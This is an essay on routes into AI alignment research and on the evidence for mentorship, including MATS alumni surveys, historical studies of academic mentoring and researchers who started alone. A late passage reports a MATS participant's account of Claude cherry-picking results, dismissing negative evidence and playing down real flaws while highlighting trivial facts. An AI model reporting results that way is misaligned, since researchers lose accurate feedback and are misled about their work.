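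A university can provide a mentor. Nanda says that even where no professor works on interpretability, some PhD students may be interested in it. For people considering a PhD, he particularly recommends David Bau's group at Northeastern University and the one led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard. He has no PhD and thinks getting one would have made his career far less successful. He advises PhD students to look seriously at their other options at least every six months and to leave if something better comes up.

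An engineering job is a slower route, but it addresses a weakness that keeps many people out. Nanda says one of the most common reasons his team turns down promising researchers is that their engineering isn't strong enough. The only remedies he can offer are working in large codebases and programming with more experienced people, and a software job provides both. MATS's interviewees added that AI companies use their own engineers to fill many of the roles that put safety research into products. These roles require skills that usually take years in industry to develop, and people can practise the work itself only at such a company. A manager in an ordinary software job probably won't teach an engineer which alignment problems are worth pursuing, so anyone taking this route still needs research projects and, eventually, a mentor for them.

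## Whether mentorship causes success: programme results and researchers who began alone

MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but doesn't explain how it got the figure or how many alumni it counted. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* quotes an earlier figure of 80% for people who took part before 2025. Some of these people would be working in the field anyway, so although either percentage would be impressive in such a competitive field, the figures don't measure how many people MATS helped to enter it or what their mentors contributed.

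### What fellows and alumni report

The 63 fellows in MATS's winter 2023-24 cohort rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, but only 38% found it the most valuable part of the programme. Pivotal's fellows give it 8.8 out of 10 for quality, but its organisers warn in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* that satisfaction scores are easy to game and aren't the same as research impact.

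*MATS alumni impact analysis*, MATS's most detailed study of its own effect, is based on a survey of alumni of the first four programmes in early to mid 2024. Of the 72 who replied (46%), 49% were working or interning in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. About 85 people didn't answer, so the share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them were in the field, to 90%, if all of them were.

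In 78% of the survey's answers about publications, alumni said the work "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have existed without MATS. That figure combines both answers, so it doesn't show how many were only "possibly". Only 8% of alumni said MATS had made a publication's quality "much higher". The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post.

In the alumni survey, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. The mentors who helped least were generally short of time or new to mentoring. The benefit therefore seems to have varied with the mentor, which is the closest the survey comes to evidence about mentorship itself. But well-known mentors attract the strongest applicants, who may find any mentor more useful.

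MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, but its write-up, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, gives no response rate. When asked how MATS had helped, alumni most often named increased skill, with 32 mentions. A stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21) got 75 mentions between them. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound.

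Not everyone benefited. One respondent to the 2024 survey thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another found the experience slightly negative overall and felt afterwards that they didn't belong in the field.

### Why the results don't isolate mentorship

The main difficulty is selection. MATS picks people who already look likely to succeed, and many of them are determined to do this work. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their own way into alignment research. MATS may therefore be reporting the effect of its selection as the effect of the programme.

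Programmes also provide money, colleagues, an office and a useful reference along with the mentor. Someone who spent the same three months in the same office with the same stipend and no mentor might do nearly as well, but nobody has tried this.

When MATS asked its winter 2023-24 cohort what they would otherwise have been doing, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said the same with a mentor, 21% said working at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% said taking classes. Comparing MATS with these alternatives therefore mostly means comparing it with other jobs and courses, so we can learn little from it about the choice between having a mentor and working alone.

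A few alumni have made that comparison themselves. In a testimonial for MATS, Thomas Larsen, now at the AI Futures Project, says he learned more than three times as fast as he would have by studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, on his own. But Larsen had to estimate how fast he would have learned alone, and MATS chose which testimonials to publish.

Thomas-Walters adds that a placement helps the field only if the employer couldn't have hired someone equally good. This matters to a donor, but a newcomer deciding whether to apply can reasonably ignore it.

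### Comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed

Thomas-Walters proposes a better test, which compares applicants who scored just above a programme's cut-off with those who scored just below it. The two groups are probably about equally good, so if the higher-scoring group later does much better, the programme is the most likely reason. Researchers have used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to study early-career grants and a start-up accelerator. Thomas-Walters would compare how many people in each group work full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Most of this information is on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the study wouldn't need a survey, but programmes would need a lawful basis for using old application scores this way.

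The assumption that luck decides the close cases looks sound. MATS (2026) examined its own selection and found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. The figures would probably be higher if mentors could also have rated the people MATS rejected, but there is still plenty of room for chance. Thomas-Walters also cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers early on and again in hindsight. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

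No programme appears to have published such a comparison. Thomas-Walters audited 17 of them, including MATS, SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship, and found that none had published any comparison group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. MATS was among the most open. Kidd replied that the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, and that MATS was working on an updated analysis.

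In the same discussion, a commenter with a background in global health suggested that MATS fill one round by lottery from its best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, that worse matches could waste the best mentors' time, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters answered that studying past applicants avoids these problems because it would not change how cohorts are chosen. That seems right, and it makes disruption a weak excuse for not having done the study.

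The study might still be too small to show whether the programme helped. Suppose MATS compared the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list with the 63 lowest-ranked people it admitted, and about two-thirds of all 126 ended up in the field. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly plus or minus 17 percentage points. A programme that raised someone's chances from 60% to 70% would usually be indistinguishable from one that did nothing. Pooling five cohorts of that size would cut the margin to about 7 points, which is why Thomas-Walters would prefer several programmes to combine their data.

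People who narrowly miss a place may also find a mentor later, by coming off the waiting list, applying again or going elsewhere. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 21.5% of 647 alumni of nine fellowships had done more than one. If many rejected applicants find another mentor, the two groups will have similar outcomes even if mentorship works very well.

The test would also miss the strongest fellows, who are nowhere near the cut-off. In a discussion of *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, one of the organisers found it plausible that the top one to five people account for most of a cohort's impact. And the test would measure the combined effect of everything the programme provides. To isolate the mentor's effect, a programme would have to vary only the mentoring, for example by giving randomly chosen fellows an extra hour of it a week.

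### Evidence from the rest of science

Perez's claim that "a lot of evidence" supports close mentorship is easier to check outside alignment, where researchers have followed scientists for decades.

The best natural experiment comes from 1933 and 1934, when the Nazi government dismissed about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, most of them because they were Jewish. Göttingen lost nearly 60% of its mathematicians, while many other departments lost none. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used these losses to separate the effect of good professors from the tendency of good students to seek them out. The study covers all 690 people who received a mathematics PhD from a German university between 1923 and 1938, and measures a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' work.

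A rise of one standard deviation in quality made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal (the average was 24%) and 10 points more likely to become a full professor (the average was 19%). It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11. These effects are large, and the study's design makes them hard to attribute to selection.

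However, Waldinger measured the average quality of a department, not what happened to students who lost their own supervisor. A strong department also offers lectures, other students and a good reputation. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that the students of highly cited professors suffered most, which suggests that supervision was part of the cause. It also reports that Waldinger ruled out worse student-teacher ratios as the whole explanation. A related study of the same dismissals, *Peer Effects in Science*, found no effect of local faculty quality on the output of other professors. Its explanation is that young researchers depend more on the people around them because they don't yet have a network elsewhere. Newcomers to alignment are in the same position, but a MATS fellow has twelve weeks, while the German students typically worked on a thesis for about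 three years.

Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017), in *Evaluating Professor Value-added*, come closer to measuring the effect of a single mentor. They used professor turnover in a leading physics graduate programme and found that a supervisor one standard deviation better raised the growth in a student's research achievement by 0.54 standard deviations.

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) studied a much larger group, 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They grouped mentors who had similar records on 11 measures, such as citations, number of students and university rank, up to the year one of them won a major scientific prize. They reasoned that students couldn't have known who would win, so similar mentors should have attracted similar students.

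The future winners' students were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves. After further adjustments, they were 2.1 times as likely to win prizes and 1.4 times as likely to be elected to the US National Academy of Sciences. Even these lower figures depend on the assumption that the two groups of students were equally able to begin with. The groups got similar first jobs, which supports this assumption, but perceptive students may have recognised exceptional mentors long before those mentors won prizes.

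The advantage also took about ten years after graduation to appear. Until then, the future winners' students had weaker records than the others, with 28 citations a year against 37. If good mentorship in alignment takes as long to help, a survey taken eighteen months after a fellowship will show no benefit or even a disadvantage.

Ma and colleagues found that protégés did best when they studied different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. The odds of winning a prize were nearly 80% lower for protégés who wrote all their papers with their mentor than for those who wrote none with them. This fits Nanda's worry that close supervision gives people too little practice at choosing their own direction, though the difference may instead arise because weaker students stay with their mentors longer.

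Two of these studies, both correlational, bear on which mentor to look for. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) reports that students of early-career advisers publish more and receive more citations than students of older ones, which mildly supports Nanda's advice to approach junior researchers. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, followed 18,856 researchers, mainly in biomedicine, and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than graduate mentors. A first mentor may therefore matter less than a later one.

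Perez is right that there is a lot of evidence, if the claim is that better mentors produce more successful researchers. But everyone in these studies had a mentor or supervisor of some kind, so the studies compare good mentors with ordinary ones and can't show how someone with no mentor would have done.

### People who began alone

The available evidence on researchers who began alone is a handful of well-known careers, most of which involved more help than the usual story suggests.

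Chris Olah has no university degree. In 2012 he received a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to pursue projects outside university, and he became known for blog posts that explained neural networks unusually clearly. He had no formal supervisor at the start, and he chose the subjects and wrote the posts himself. But in his 2014 post on neural networks and topology, he thanked several people for comments and encouragement, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen. Olah went on to work at Google Brain, lead interpretability research at OpenAI and co-found Anthropic.

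Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. By the end of the year the group had released the Pile, a large collection of training text, and open models followed in 2021. Members got their feedback mostly from one another, and outside organisations provided the computing. Leahy and Black later co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company, and Gao joined OpenAI. The group had a published model to aim at and could see whether its own models worked, so it needed less of a mentor's judgement.

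The clearest case of solo work is the "logit lens", which a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist posted on LessWrong in August 2020. A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally produces its prediction only after the last one. The author applied that final step to the earlier layers of GPT-2 and found that a reasonable guess at the next word often forms partway through, then gets refined. Public feedback came from readers after the result was posted. Other researchers adopted the method and improved it, notably with the "tuned lens" in 2023. Nanda and Ngo think people can do this kind of work alone: a small experiment on a public model, with results the author can see immediately.

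Hoagy Cunningham and his co-authors are a poor example of researchers who began alone. Their 2023 paper showed that sparse autoencoders could find readable features inside real language models, and it helped start a wave of work on the method. Cunningham later joined Anthropic. Newcomers did much of the work on the paper, but it lists MATS among Cunningham's affiliations, and its last author, Lee Sharkey, was an experienced researcher who had already published work on the same idea in toy models.

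Nanda is a mixed case. He has no PhD, but he worked at Anthropic under Olah, the field's leading figure, before spending part of 2022 on independent research. In that period, without a boss, he worked out how a small model had learned modular addition, which became his best-known early work. Tom Lieberum worked with him on the first version, and Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, co-authored the eventual paper.

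These careers show that people can start without a mentor, as Ngo also says. How often this works is unknown, because nobody counts the people who tried and gave up. Ten successes would be a 20% success rate if 50 people had tried, but 0.2% if 5,000 had. Several of these people also started when the field was tiny, with few mentors available and many easy questions still open. Beginners today have much better tutorials but far more competition.

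### Language models as mentors

Nanda thought in 2025 that language models often do better than novices but struggle to match experts. If so, a beginner working alone should gain a lot from using a model. But a beginner is also badly placed to notice when the model's advice stops being good.

In *The serious people are in War Mode*, a MATS participant describes working with Anthropic's model Claude. The participant found that it would cherry-pick results, dismiss negative evidence as noise and miss fairly simple flaws in an experiment's design. It put green tick marks next to trivial facts, such as the number of rows in a dataset, while playing down real problems. Claude was failing to provide the scepticism about results that Nanda expects from a mentor. Even in a mentored programme, the participant didn't recognise these failures as a consistent pattern until quite late, after months of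 work. This is one person's experience, the participant hadn't tried other companies' models, and models change quickly.

A little evidence suggests that language models agree loosely with mentors about which applicants are promising. For summer 2026, MATS had language models score applicants' materials. Among empirical-track applicants who reached mentors' review, an applicant whom a mentor had ranked got a higher combined score than one whom no mentor had ranked about 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. However, judging an application is a different task from judging an experiment.

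A beginner can test how well a model reviews research by planting a flaw in an experiment, such as letting some of the test data into the training set, and asking the model to review the design without hinting that anything is wrong. If the model misses the flaw, the beginner shouldn't rely on its review alone to judge a real result. Even a model that finds the flaw may miss mistakes that only an experienced researcher would think to look for, since beginners can only plant flaws they already know about.
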